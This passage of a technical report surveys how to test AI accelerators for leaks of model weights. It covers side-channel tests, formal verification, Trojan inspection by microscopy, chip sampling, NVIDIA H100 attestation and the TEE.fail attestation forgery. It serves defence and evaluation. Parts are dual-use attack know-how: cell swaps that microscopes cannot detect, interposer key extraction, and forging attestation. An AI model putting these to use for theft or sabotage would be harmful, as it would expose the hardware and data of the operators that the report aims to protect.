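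Mohammadi and colleagues name three secrets that attackers seek from deep-learning hardware: a model's architecture, its weights and its inputs. Testing for architecture leakage would be almost pointless because bigger layers take longer to compute, so nearly every accelerator would fail unless it slowed all its work to hide the difference. An examiner can test for prompt leakage by keeping the weights the same and comparing one fixed prompt with random prompts of equal length. The replies must also be equal in length, because Horvath and colleagues could determine the number of generated tokens from a card's radio signal.

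Leakage of weights is harder to test for, partly because it is less obvious what should stay fixed. Mikulec, Breier and Hou tested a small network on an embedded chip by keeping one weight constant and varying the input that the chip multiplied by it. Any difference in the signal showed that it depended on the input, which could help an attacker who knows the inputs work out the weight. But a chip could fail this test simply because it leaks the input while fetching it from memory.

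Saarinen's remedy for encryption keys works better here. He keeps the public parts the same and changes only the secret. For an accelerator, this means keeping the prompt the same and changing the weights. This is easy because the examiner can load any weights onto an accelerator, whereas an encryption key may be sealed inside the chip.

The choice of fixed weights can decide whether the test detects a leak. Suppose a chip's power use rises with the number of 1 bits in an 8-bit weight. Random weights have four 1 bits on average. The number 15, or 00001111 in binary, also has four, so it produces the same average signal as random weights, and no number of traces would reveal a difference. A fixed weight of 0 has no 1 bits. If each 1 bit adds a unit of power and the noise has a standard deviation of 40 units, d is 0.1 for this weight, and about 11,000 traces would expose the leak.

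Whitnall and Oswald describe the same effect in ciphers, where it matters less because a cipher scrambles its input so thoroughly that at least some internal values should differ strongly from the average. An accelerator test needs several sets of fixed weights because a single multiplication doesn't scramble its input in this way.

The result also depends on the workload. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, number formats, software optimisation and hardware scheduling all add noise to the traces. More noise lowers d, which makes the test easier to pass. A manufacturer that chose its own workload could make its chip look better by running a large batch with busy scheduling instead of a single request. A batch size of one gives the strictest test, while the largest batch in commercial use is closer to what a spy in a data centre would face.

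The examiner also has to decide where to put the probe, which sets the evaluation boundary. Probes beside the chip's capacitors test the accelerator. An antenna outside the server case tests the accelerator and its shielding together, and one outside the building tests the whole site. A chip that fails the first test may pass the others, but those results are valid only for buyers who keep the case closed and don't let strangers into the building.

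The hardest decision is how much leakage to tolerate. An accelerator without masking computes directly on the weights, so it will fail the test if the examiner records enough traces. Masking would reduce the leakage, but Mikulec and colleagues note that it can require a lot of extra computation, which is a serious drawback in a chip that people buy for its speed. The tolerance should be close to zero for keys, which are the better target for a thief, and can be higher for weights.

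### A candidate protocol

A test for leakage of weights could run as follows:

1. The examiner chooses a published model, fixes the software version, the prompts and the length of the replies, and selects two batch sizes: one, and the largest in commercial use.
2. The examiner picks a block of weights in one layer. Before each run in the fixed set, the examiner writes the same values into the block. Before each run in the random set, the examiner writes new values drawn from that layer's usual range. Both sets involve a write to memory, so the write itself does not distinguish them, and the runs alternate at random.
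3. Ten sensors record the power supply and the radio signal at positions from the chip's capacitors to the outside of the server case.
4. Before the first measurement, the examiner and the buyer agree on the error rates and the weakest leak to look for, and calculate the number of traces.
5. The examiner compares the averages at every point while the chosen layer is running, then repeats the comparison with a test that also detects changes in spread.
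6. Wherever a leak appears, the examiner tries to recover a weight from it and reports how many traces the best attack needed.

The fifth step uses a second test because TVLA compares averages, which can miss leaks that matter. Mikulec and colleagues protected their network by shuffling its multiplications and then applied the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the full distributions of values in two sets. It detected leaks at points where TVLA found none. They recovered the byte that sets a weight's approximate size from two of the points the test identified.

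In the sixth step, the examiner has the advantages of a very strong attacker, such as knowing the inputs and all the neighbouring weights. Azouaoui and colleagues recommend starting from this worst case and then removing the advantages one at a time to see how much harder the attack becomes. If the attack fails with all these advantages, the leak is probably of little use to a thief who has fewer.

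If each trace has 100,000 points, ten sensors produce a million comparisons. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% means limiting the risk to 0.00000005 per comparison, which raises the threshold from 4.5 to about 5.45. Finding a leak of d = 0.01 with 80% power then takes about 1.6 million traces for each batch size. That is manageable, since Horvath and colleagues recorded two million from the RTX 4090. A leak of d = 0.001 takes 160 million.

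The verdict still depends on choices that statistics cannot settle, such as the smallest leak to look for. Suppose a chip has a leak of d = 0.02 at one point. If the examiner and the buyer agree to look for leaks of 0.04, the formula gives about 99,000 traces, and the comparison of averages misses this leak 99 times out of 100. If they agree on 0.01, the formula gives more traces, the comparison finds the leak almost every time, and the chip fails. To justify either number, they would have to know how many traces a thief needs at each size of leak, and no published attack provides this for a data-centre accelerator.

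The choice of weights is also arbitrary, since the examiner tests only a few out of billions and another layer might leak more. Saarinen argues that the industry needs an agreed set of test inputs for encryption, so that different laboratories reach the same result. Accelerator makers would need one too, but publishing every detail would encourage them to design for the test, a risk Saarinen also raises. A maker that knew the layer and batch size in advance could reduce the leakage for those alone. The examiner could publish the procedure but choose the layer and batch size at random after the maker hands over the chip.

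## Checking the design before manufacture

Before tape-out, an engineer can still remove a leak by editing the RTL design. The engineer can also see more than any probe could show, because a simulator reports the value of every wire in every clock cycle. But design checks cover only rules that somebody has written down, and they apply to a description of the chip rather than the manufactured chip.

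### From a threat model to properties

Chipmakers test their designs heavily, mostly to see whether the chip meets its specification. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues point out in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) that these tests rarely check whether the design also permits something malicious. A security property is a rule about what must never happen, precise enough for a program to check. To write one, an engineer has to know what needs protection, what the attacker controls and what the attacker can observe.

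Suppose companies A and B rent the same accelerator. A's data sits in the chip's memory, and B can run any program and time it. The property to check is that A's data affects neither B's outputs nor when they arrive. The property must cover timing because contention attacks rely only on timing.

Suppose an attacker can write anything to the memory chip that stores the accelerator's firmware. The property to check is that the control processor runs code only if that code has passed its signature check and has not changed since. Without the last condition, the attacker could swap the code after the check.

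A single recording of the chip running can expose a violation of the firmware rule, because it would show a cycle in which unsigned code ran. Checking the rule about A and B requires comparing two runs with different data for A, because a single run cannot show what B would have seen if A's data had been different. Several of the methods below can therefore check the firmware rule but not the rule about A and B.

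### Linting, simulation and fuzzing

A linter scans the RTL code for patterns that often indicate a mistake, without running the design. Security linters look for the kinds of flaws listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. In *Security Verification in Practice*, A R and Maitra describe using one at the chipmaker Marvell. It flagged control circuits with no defined behaviour for unexpected states, unconnected ports, and settings that somebody could change just after a reset, before the access controls took effect.

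It also flagged comparisons that work byte by byte. If a circuit checks a password this way and stops at the first wrong byte, its running time reveals how many bytes were right. An attacker then needs at most 2,048 guesses for an eight-byte password, instead of up to 2⁶⁴.

Engineers can run linting throughout the design work because it takes few resources, and they need little security training to use it. But linting cannot track the design's behaviour over time, so it cannot establish that unsigned firmware never runs. It also raises false alarms. A R and Maitra had to inspect some warnings by hand because the tool had misclassified reset signals.

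Simulation runs the design on chosen inputs and can check the firmware rule in every cycle. Fuzzing generates the inputs automatically and concentrates on those that take the design into states no earlier test reached. Islam and colleagues mention WhisperFuzz, a fuzzer that finds timing leaks in processor designs. A failed test is strong evidence because it gives the engineer a recording of the failure and an input that reproduces it.

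A passed test is much weaker evidence. Suppose a malicious circuit activates only when it receives one specific 64-bit number. At a million random tests per second, a simulator would need about 585,000 years on average to hit that number.

Engineers usually combine these methods. Paria and colleagues did so in three contests in 2024 and 2025. The organisers planted flaws in OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, and gave competitors the RTL code. When a failed simulation led the team to a suspicious circuit, for example, they examined it with another tool. They reported a flaw only after reproducing it in a test or a formal proof tool.

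### Tracking where a secret goes

Information flow tracking adds an extra bit, called a taint, to every signal in the design. The engineer sets the secret's taint to 1, and each gate passes it on if the secret can affect the gate's output. A taint that reaches a forbidden place, such as B's output, indicates a possible leak.

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Its taint rule is

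$$o_t = (a \land b_t) \lor (b \land a_t) \lor (a_t \land b_t)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are their taints, and $o_t$ is the taint of the output; ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Suppose $b$ is a bit of A's data and $a$ is a public signal that is 1 only while A is using the chip. The first two rows show how the gate protects A's data, and the third shows why the rule's last term is necessary.

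| Situation | a and its taint | b and its taint | Output taint | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is using the chip | 1, taint 0 | 0 or 1, taint 1 | 1 | The output equals the secret bit |
| B is using the chip | 0, taint 0 | 0 or 1, taint 1 | 0 | The output is 0 whatever the secret is |
| Both inputs are secret | 0, taint 1 | 0, taint 1 | 1 | If both secrets were 1, the output would change |

A cruder rule that taints the output whenever any input is tainted would report a leak in the second row, even though the gate blocks the data.

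Some false alarms remain because the analysis works out the taint at each gate from that gate's inputs alone. If a circuit compares a secret bit with itself, the answer is always the same, but it is still marked as tainted. Encrypted data causes a similar problem because it depends on the key, so it is still tainted when it leaves the chip. An engineer has to declare that output safe, and the result of the check then depends on the engineer's judgement.

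When engineers track taints in simulation, they can miss some paths, because a taint moves only through circuits that a test exercises. A R and Maitra therefore recommend waiting until at least 70% of the ordinary functional tests are complete before starting. In one of their trials, the tool raised a false alarm that outside traffic could reach a protected part of the chip. They had started tracking behind the circuit that enforces access rights, where all the traffic was already authorised, instead of in front of it.

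A R and Maitra's account shows that a large chipmaker can fit these methods into its normal work, but it cannot show how many flaws the methods miss. They tested designs with no known bugs and designs with artificial bugs, and Marvell's confidentiality rules kept them from describing any actual bugs.

### Proving that a secret makes no difference

Formal verification turns the design into logical formulas and has a solver search for any input and state that would break a property. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds in every case the formulas cover, including inputs that no tester would have tried.

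The formal version of the rule about A and B is noninterference. The engineer gives the solver two copies of the design, which start in the same state and receive the same public inputs. Only the secret differs. The public outputs must then match in every cycle:

$$\left(\forall t:\; p^{(1)}_t = p^{(2)}_t\right) \;\Rightarrow\; \left(\forall t:\; o^{(1)}_t = o^{(2)}_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ and $o_t$ are the public inputs and outputs in cycle $t$, and the numbers in brackets identify the copy. For the shared accelerator, A's data is the secret, and the public inputs include B's program. If a result reaches B one cycle later in one copy than in the other, the property fails, even if the result is the same.

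Checking two copies of a design doubles the size of the problem, but the symmetry between the copies can also save work. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a prover that exploits this symmetry. When the prover rules out a combination of states, it also rules out the same combination with the copies swapped. On ten designs, this and a second shortcut made proofs up to 49.3 times faster. The designs were small; one was a 64-bit multiplier with about 7,900 gates.

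Full noninterference is too strict for model weights, because a model's answers have to depend on them, though the timing of those answers does not. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides a design's signals into data and control. Control signals include those that start a computation or indicate that a result is ready. Only the control outputs have to match in the two copies of the design. An accelerator that saves time by skipping multiplications by zero would fail this test, because its running time could reveal how many of the weights were zero.

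### Unique Program Execution Checking

Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues (2018), in *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, applied the two-copy method to a whole processor. Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC) looks for programs whose behaviour or timing depends on data they have no right to read. Earlier taint-based proofs required an engineer to guess which path the secret might take, while UPEC searches them all:

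1. The engineer marks a protected location in memory, and the tool builds two copies of the processor that differ only in the value stored there.
2. The solver starts both copies in the same arbitrary state instead of at power-up. A few cycles can then represent any earlier history. Some of these states could never occur in practice, so the engineer adds assumptions to exclude them.
3. The solver looks for any program that makes the copies differ.
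4. If the difference appears in a register that programs can read, the secret has leaked. If it appears only in a hidden register, the tool issues a warning that the secret has moved and might travel further.
5. For each warning, the engineer either changes the design or proves that the secret goes no further.

Fadiheh and colleagues tried the method on RocketChip, an open-source processor. They changed 17 of its roughly 250,000 lines to make the cache faster, and the new version passed all the functional tests but had a leak. A program could try to use a secret byte as a memory address, and although the processor blocked the attempt, the cache had already begun to respond. If the address fell on a part of the cache that was still completing an earlier write, the processor paused. An attacker could find the byte by trying up to 256 positions for that write and seeing which one caused the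 delay.

UPEC produced its first warning about this leak after one minute and found the complete leak after three, without being given a description of the attack. It found no such leak in the original RocketChip, but it did find a bug in the memory protection that let privileged software move the start of a region that should have stayed locked until the next restart. The developers have since fixed the bug. The most laborious part of the analysis took ten person-days, which is little compared with the years of work that go into a processor.

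Deutschmann and colleagues adapted UPEC to prove that timing does not depend on data.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Two AES and three SHA circuits | Timing does not depend on the data |
| BasicRSA, an encryption circuit | Timing depends on the key |
| Ibex, a small processor, in its constant-time mode | Misaligned memory accesses still produce a different number of memory requests |
| CVA6, a larger processor | Division time depends on the numbers; a read can wait for an unrelated write |
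| BOOM, a processor that reorders its instructions | Multiplication and simpler integer arithmetic pass; division, square roots and branches fail |

The Ibex result is the most relevant to accelerators, because OpenTitan uses this processor and its developers had already verified it extensively. The developers clarified the documentation and said they would consider a fix.

Some proofs for BOOM took more than 20 hours, until Deutschmann and colleagues reduced the problem to a single cycle. If $C_t$ stands for the values of all the control registers in cycle $t$, the solver has to prove that

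$$C^{(1)}_t = C^{(2)}_t \;\Rightarrow\; C^{(1)}_{t+1} = C^{(2)}_{t+1}$$

If this step holds for any contents of the data registers, control registers that match at the start will always match. To find which registers belong in $C$, the engineer first includes them all. Each counterexample reveals a register that receives secret data. If that register only stores data, the engineer removes it from $C$ and tries again. For the SHA-512 circuit, this left five of 37 signals in $C$. For BOOM, the final proofs took five seconds each.

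*MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) later extended UPEC to entire microcontrollers, and *VeriCHERI* (2024) extended it to processors with a memory-protection scheme called CHERI. None of these designs is an AI accelerator. Accelerators consist largely of multipliers, and multiplication usually overwhelms formal tools. Encouragingly, it caused Deutschmann and colleagues no difficulty, because their solver tracks only the differences between the copies, not the numbers themselves.

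### Language models and the NVDLA case study

Writing properties and tests takes expert time, and engineers have begun to use language models for part of the work. Paria and colleagues used commercial models to suggest possible bugs, match them to CWE entries and draft properties. They treated the output as candidates to confirm by simulation or formal proof.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), whose RTL code NVIDIA has published. It examines one block, the CSB master, which receives configuration commands and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. Some of these commands control the circuits that read and write memory, so anyone who can send them may be able to redirect a model's weights or outputs.

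The property was that the block should forward a command only if the sender has the necessary privilege. An automated workflow built on language models listed the assets, described the threat, planned the tests and wrote the test code. It classified the suspected flaw as CWE-1220, access control that is too coarse. Each command is a 50-bit packet with a 16-bit address, 32 bits of data and two control bits, which leaves no room to identify the sender. The block's "ready" signal is also permanently on.

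Hasan and colleagues checked the models' conclusions by running the tests in a simulator, with monitors at the block's entrance and exits. The block accepted all 31 test commands. The monitors recorded 30 of them, 29 writes and one read, reaching other parts of the accelerator. The remaining command went to an unused address, which had no monitor. Hasan and colleagues reported no formal proof.

The simulation confirms that the block forwards commands without a privilege check. Whether this is a flaw depends on the surrounding chip, which may stop unauthorised commands before they reach the block, so Hasan and colleagues restrict their claim to the block itself. The experiment is an easy test of the language models, because the packet has no sender field and anyone who reads the code can see that the check is missing. It shows that models can write a coherent set of working tests for a real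 accelerator block, but not that they would find a subtle leak such as the one in the modified RocketChip.

If a model reports a flaw that does not exist, a simulator catches the mistake. Simulation gives less protection against a badly written property. If a model drafts a firmware property that applies only in a mode the chip never enters, that property will pass every test and every proof. Someone has to check that the property can fail, for instance by planting a flaw that should violate it.

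### Estimating leakage from simulated switching

The methods described so far deal with values and timing. To estimate power leakage, an engineer counts how many bits change in each cycle of a simulation and uses the counts as a stand-in for the chip's power use. The engineer can then attack these simulated power traces or run a leakage test such as TVLA on them.

A R and Maitra attacked simulated traces of two AES circuits, one unprotected and one with masking. They recovered none of the unprotected circuit's 16 key parts from 500 traces, seven from 1,000 and all 16 from 5,000. They recovered none of the masked circuit's key from 10,000 traces. They had not shown that the method worked for other ciphers or for several encryption circuits at once.

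In *CISELEAKS*, Jayasena, Bachmann and Mishra ran leakage tests on simulations of eight processor units that speed up AES and SHA, and seven units failed. They set the probability of a false alarm at 0.05, the 2016 standard's setting, which Whitnall and Oswald criticised. The result is a good reason to examine all seven units, but weaker evidence that all seven leak.

Engineers can simulate attacks on weights before the RTL code exists. In *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators*, Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues (2023) modelled a grid of nine multiply-and-add units, a tiny version of the array inside a TPU. Without noise, they recovered all nine weights by comparing predicted bit changes with the simulated power use, although a weight was hard to tell from its double or its half. This attack failed completely when added noise brought the signal-to-noise ratio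 below 3.5. An attacker who had practised on an identical device could still recover every weight at a ratio of 2, using 15 power traces per weight.

There is little evidence that such simulations predict measurements on silicon. Nešković and colleagues compared their model with a commercial tool that estimates power from the netlist, the list of gates and wires that software generates from the RTL code. For a single unit, the correlation between the two reached 0.65, so the model accounted for at most about 42% of the variation. For the grid of nine, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, was 0.27. This is weak for a grid so much smaller than a real accelerator's, though Nešković and colleagues call it moderate.

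The researchers did not measure a chip. They say netlist estimates come close to measurements on silicon, but their cited source is a product page from Synopsys, which sells the tool.

A real chip is likely to leak differently from its RTL simulation for physical reasons. Signals reach a real gate at slightly different moments, so its output may flicker before it settles, and an RTL simulation leaves out these flickers. They can matter for masking, which splits a secret into separate parts, because a flicker may briefly depend on more than one part. Radio emission also depends on the chip's layout and packaging, which do not exist yet when engineers write the RTL code. Measurement noise, however, makes a real attack harder than a simulated one.

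Simulated leakage is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a circuit, or for finding the part that leaks most while it is still cheap to change. A buyer cannot use it to determine how many traces a thief would need. A R and Maitra also consider side-channel analysis much more valuable on the finished chip.

### Where design checks break down

A design can satisfy every property on the list and still be insecure because the list is incomplete. For example, the property "unsigned firmware never runs" still allows the chip to run an old version that has a valid signature and a known vulnerability. Preventing this requires a separate property about version numbers. With UPEC, the engineer doesn't need to predict the attack, but still has to name the secret and decide what the attacker can observe. UPEC's model doesn't cover an attacker with a radio probe.

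Proofs also depend on assumptions. UPEC assumes that the operating system never gives the secret to an ordinary program. An engineer verifying an accelerator might similarly assume that the driver clears local memory between customers. The proof would then succeed even for a GPU with the leftover-data flaw that Sorensen and Khlaaf found. A buyer who hears that a design is "formally verified" should ask which properties were proved and under which assumptions.

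Design size is a harder limit. Tan and colleagues say that formal security verification has been confined to small systems and does not scale to real-world designs, while Deutschmann and colleagues call their method scalable even to complex processors. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Deutschmann and colleagues reduced the models that the solver examined by removing large blocks, such as caches, and leaving some instructions out of the proof. The CVA6 processor stores almost 700,000 bits and BOOM more than 500,000, but their models had about 24,000 and 47,000, counting both copies.

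A block can be removed safely if it receives the same inputs in both copies, because it then produces the same outputs. This works less well for an accelerator that A and B share, because A's data passes through much of the chip. A data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors, and none of these papers attempts a proof on a design close to that size. Proofs are realistic for the root of trust, the circuits that handle keys and the logic that controls access to memory. These are small, and a flaw in any of them could expose the whole model.

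Purchased components create another gap. Chip designers buy many blocks from other companies, and Paria and colleagues warn that a flaw or hidden Trojan in one of them can compromise the entire chip. If A's data enters such a block, the two copies receive different inputs there, and the engineer can no longer assume that the outputs match. Deutschmann and colleagues suggest either putting the block back into the model or analysing it separately, but both require readable source code, which the buyer may not receive. Without it, the engineer can only encrypt the data before it enters the block, keep secrets away from the block entirely, or trust the supplier.

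Finally, RTL code describes circuits that always work as intended. An attacker may make a chip skip the signature check by briefly disturbing its supply voltage, even if a proof shows that the check always happens. Engineers can add such faults to the model. Islam and colleagues describe a tool, SoFI, that does this, but they note that its results may be wrong for a kind of fault it has no description of. Checking the RTL code also cannot reveal a Trojan added at the factory.

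## Checking delivered chips and the assembled cluster

Most companies that design chips send a layout file, which gives the position of every transistor and wire, to another company's factory for manufacturing. The buyer of a finished accelerator therefore cannot assume that it matches the design that examiners approved. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) describes how an attacker could insert a hardware Trojan at this stage, for instance by changing the file in transit, breaking into the factory's file storage or altering the masks that print the circuits. A single employee with access to the files could do it, because the production line would then make the altered chip as usual.

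### Looking for Trojans with an electron microscope

A Trojan can be very small. Engineers assemble a chip's logic from standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each compute a simple function such as AND. An attacker can change the logic by swapping one cell for another of the same width, without moving the neighboring cells. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the swap if it has no effect until a rare trigger occurs, and no update can remove it from a finished chip.

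An inspector can look at the transistors directly. According to Dorschel and colleagues, methods that leave a chip intact either need a particle accelerator as their X-ray source or show too little detail. Inspectors therefore grind and etch the chip until its cells are visible, photograph them with a scanning electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. The work requires expensive equipment and many hours, and usually destroys the chip.

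Puschner and colleagues (2023) tried this on four chips from manufacturing processes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process with finer details. The chips differed from their layouts in 40 cases, and the people searching did not know what to look for or where, as the trade publication All About Circuits reported. Their algorithm found 37 of the 40, according to *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a press release from CASA, a research cluster in Bochum, Germany, that took part in the study. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of cells.

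According to Electronics For You, the algorithm also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. This is roughly one in 3,000, few enough for people to check by eye. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms.

The misses at 28 nanometres could have come from the poorer pictures or from the greater number of cell types in newer processes, which makes more of them look alike. To separate these causes, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures. They averaged many pictures of each type of cell, which removes much of the noise, and reduced each average to the positions of its vias, the vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. This method missed none of the original 40 changes. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips but more on the 65-nanometre chip, where it mistook bright specks for vias.

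They then compared all pairs of cells that had the same width but different functions. In every process, some pairs looked too alike to tell apart reliably in these pictures, and such pairs were most common at 28 nanometres. In most of these pairs, one cell computes the opposite of the other. For example, one supplies a constant 0 and the other a constant 1. If a design relies on that constant to keep a debugging port closed, swapping that one cell opens the port.

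Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design a Trojan for Ibex, the small processor in OpenTitan. The Trojan gives a program privileges it should not have, and their own method cannot detect it. The perfect score on the 40 original changes is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because Puschner's team picked the replacement cells at random, while a competent attacker would pick ones the method cannot detect.

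Better microscopes could distinguish some of the lookalike pairs by showing how the factory treated the silicon under each cell, but covering a whole chip this way would be slow and expensive. The cheaper remedy is for engineers to list the pairs in advance and tell their design software to avoid them. Dorschel and colleagues estimate that this would have little effect on chip area or speed. A release condition could require this, but only at tape-out. It would also not cover attackers who change the factory's process instead of swapping cells, whom the study did not consider.

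Current data-centre accelerators are made with processes several generations newer than 28 nanometres, and none of these experiments imaged such a chip. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nanometres, but it used layouts instead of finished chips. Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to secure layouts against Trojans, and three specialists tried to insert them. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. This is evidence that Trojans remain feasible in newer processes, but the contest did not test how many a microscope would find.

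### How many chips to destroy

Since inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a fraction $p$ of the chips carries a Trojan and the buyer picks $n$ at random from a large order, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1 chip in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 3,000. If each chip costs, say, $30,000, testing that many would destroy $90 million worth of hardware.

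The table applies the same reasoning to an order of 100,000 accelerators and accounts for the buyer never picking the same chip twice.

| Bad chips in the order | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every Trojan in the sample. If the inspector recognises only a fraction $s$ of them, $p$ becomes $ps$ in the formula. At the 2023 study's 92.5% success rate, the sample needed when 1 chip in 1,000 is bad grows from about 3,000 to about 3,240. If the attacker used only invisible swaps, $s$ is zero and no sample is large enough.

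The result of sampling depends most on where the attacker struck. Altering the masks puts the Trojan into every chip printed from them, so the buyer needs to destroy only one chip per set of masks to check for it. An attacker who swaps a few chips in a warehouse is very unlikely to be caught by sampling. A spy may need only one bad accelerator if it leaks the key that decrypts the weights, and the last row of the table shows how hard it is to find a single bad chip.

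Destructive inspection gives only indirect evidence about the chips that go into service. If a sample of 300 is clean, the buyer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the chips are bad, so almost 1,000 chips in this order could still be bad. Even that conclusion fails if the attacker can influence which chips are sampled. A supplier who knows that the buyer always tests the first pallet will put the bad chips on another one. The buyer should therefore draw the sample after delivery, from all the pallets, and keep the rest under guard until they are installed.

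Non-destructive checks can cover every unit. The SL5 draft calls for inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. These can reveal a counterfeit chip or an extra component on a circuit board. A single swapped cell is far too small to see with ordinary X-ray equipment, and Dorschel and colleagues expect it would also be hard to find with electrical and power measurements, though they did not test this.

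### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

A chip can match its layout and still lack protections the buyer paid for. Thiergart and colleagues list the hardware features an accelerator needs before it may handle the most sensitive models, and propose an acceptance test for some of them.

| Feature | What the accelerator has to do | Part of the acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage | Hold its identity keys where the host cannot read them | Only through attestation |
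| Attestation | Prove its identity and firmware to remote parties and to other accelerators, without relying on the host | Yes |
| Memory isolation | Block the host from memory that holds sensitive data, under settings that the host cannot override | Yes |
| Firmware verification | Refuse firmware without the manufacturer's signature | Yes |
| Program verification | Check the signature on every other program as well | Not mentioned |
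| Link encryption | Encrypt all data that it sends to other accelerators | Not mentioned |
| Tamper protection | Detect physical attacks on its cores and memory, and possibly erase its secrets | Not mentioned |

In the acceptance test, the buyer checks on a sample of accelerators that memory isolation blocks the host from protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft sets neither a sample size nor a procedure. To test isolation, the buyer could load a known pattern into protected memory and search for it from the host with full administrator rights. To test attestation, the buyer could change one bit of a genuine report and confirm that the verifying software rejects it. To test the firmware check, the buyer could try to load an old version with a valid signature as well as an unsigned one.

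Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, ran something close to an isolation test on NVIDIA's H100. They used the host to read all roughly 4.2 million positions in one of the windows through which it can control the GPU. With the GPU's confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned a value. NVIDIA does not publish what these positions do. They may be harmless controls that a data centre needs for maintenance, but an examiner with only the measurements cannot tell whether the chip has passed.

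Testing a sample of chips is adequate for finding design faults, because every unit shares them. It is much less effective at finding tampering, for the reasons in the table of bad chips. None of these three checks damages the chip, so a buyer could automate them and run them on every unit.

A pass would also leave part of the isolation requirement untested. The draft asks the accelerator to enforce isolation independently, but on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, isolation depends on a TEE in the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell therefore falls short of the requirement. A test that only checks whether the host can read the memory could miss this, because the host can't read it as long as the TEE works.

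### How an NVIDIA GPU proves what it is

Attestation is the only check in the acceptance test that buyers already repeat routinely after installation. On the H100, it works in the following steps, as Gu and colleagues reconstructed them from NVIDIA's software, patents and documents:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can change later. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that this key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
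2. At start-up, permanent code on the chip loads the first firmware and checks its signature. The GPU combines its fused secret with fingerprints of the firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key.
3. A program called the verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which runs from the attestation key through the identity key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier substitutes its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
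4. The verifier checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 measurements, which are fingerprints of components such as firmware and settings, and it identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's list of correct values for those versions and checks the signature on the list.
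7. The verifier compares every measurement with the list. One mismatch means that the GPU fails. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

A pass is good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU has loaded NVIDIA-approved software. All of that evidence comes from NVIDIA, which issues the keys and certificates, keeps the revocation list and publishes the correct values. If a Trojan changes the circuits but not the firmware, the measurements stay the same and the GPU passes.

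Approved software can have weaknesses too. Gu and colleagues traced six routes by which data moves between the host and the H100. On the route for management commands, the system encrypted the commands but not the markers that record their place in the queue. An attacker who controls the host could alter these markers to repeat, drop or reorder commands, but could not read the commands themselves. On another route, the time a transfer took roughly indicated its size. The researchers could not assess the route that ordinary AI programs use, because NVIDIA has not published the software involved. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

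The verifier could not contact NVIDIA for the online steps at the highest security level, because the SL5 draft forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world. The operator would have to carry revocation data and reference values into the building regularly, and a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA had just revoked would keep passing verification until the next delivery.

### TEE.fail

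NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the host's processor. The verifier runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a section of the host that the processor isolates from the operator. The processor also encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A remote customer trusts the verifier's result for the GPU because the processor supplies its own attestation for the virtual machine.

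An attack made public in October 2025 broke this arrangement. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed an interposer in servers with current DDR5 memory. An interposer is a small circuit board that taps the signals between a processor and its memory. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

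The processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the same data produces the same encrypted text each time, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. Chuang and colleagues watched these repetitions while an Intel processor signed an attestation, and recovered the secret key behind its attestations. The machine was fully up to date by Intel's own status check. With the key, they could falsely attest that any computer was running a protected virtual machine. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

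One attack defeated GPU attestation without attacking a GPU. The attackers took a valid NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, while the work ran without protection. NVIDIA's certificates and measurements were all correct. But the customer relied on the host's processor to confirm that the attested GPU was the one doing the work, and the attackers could forge that confirmation with the processor's stolen key.

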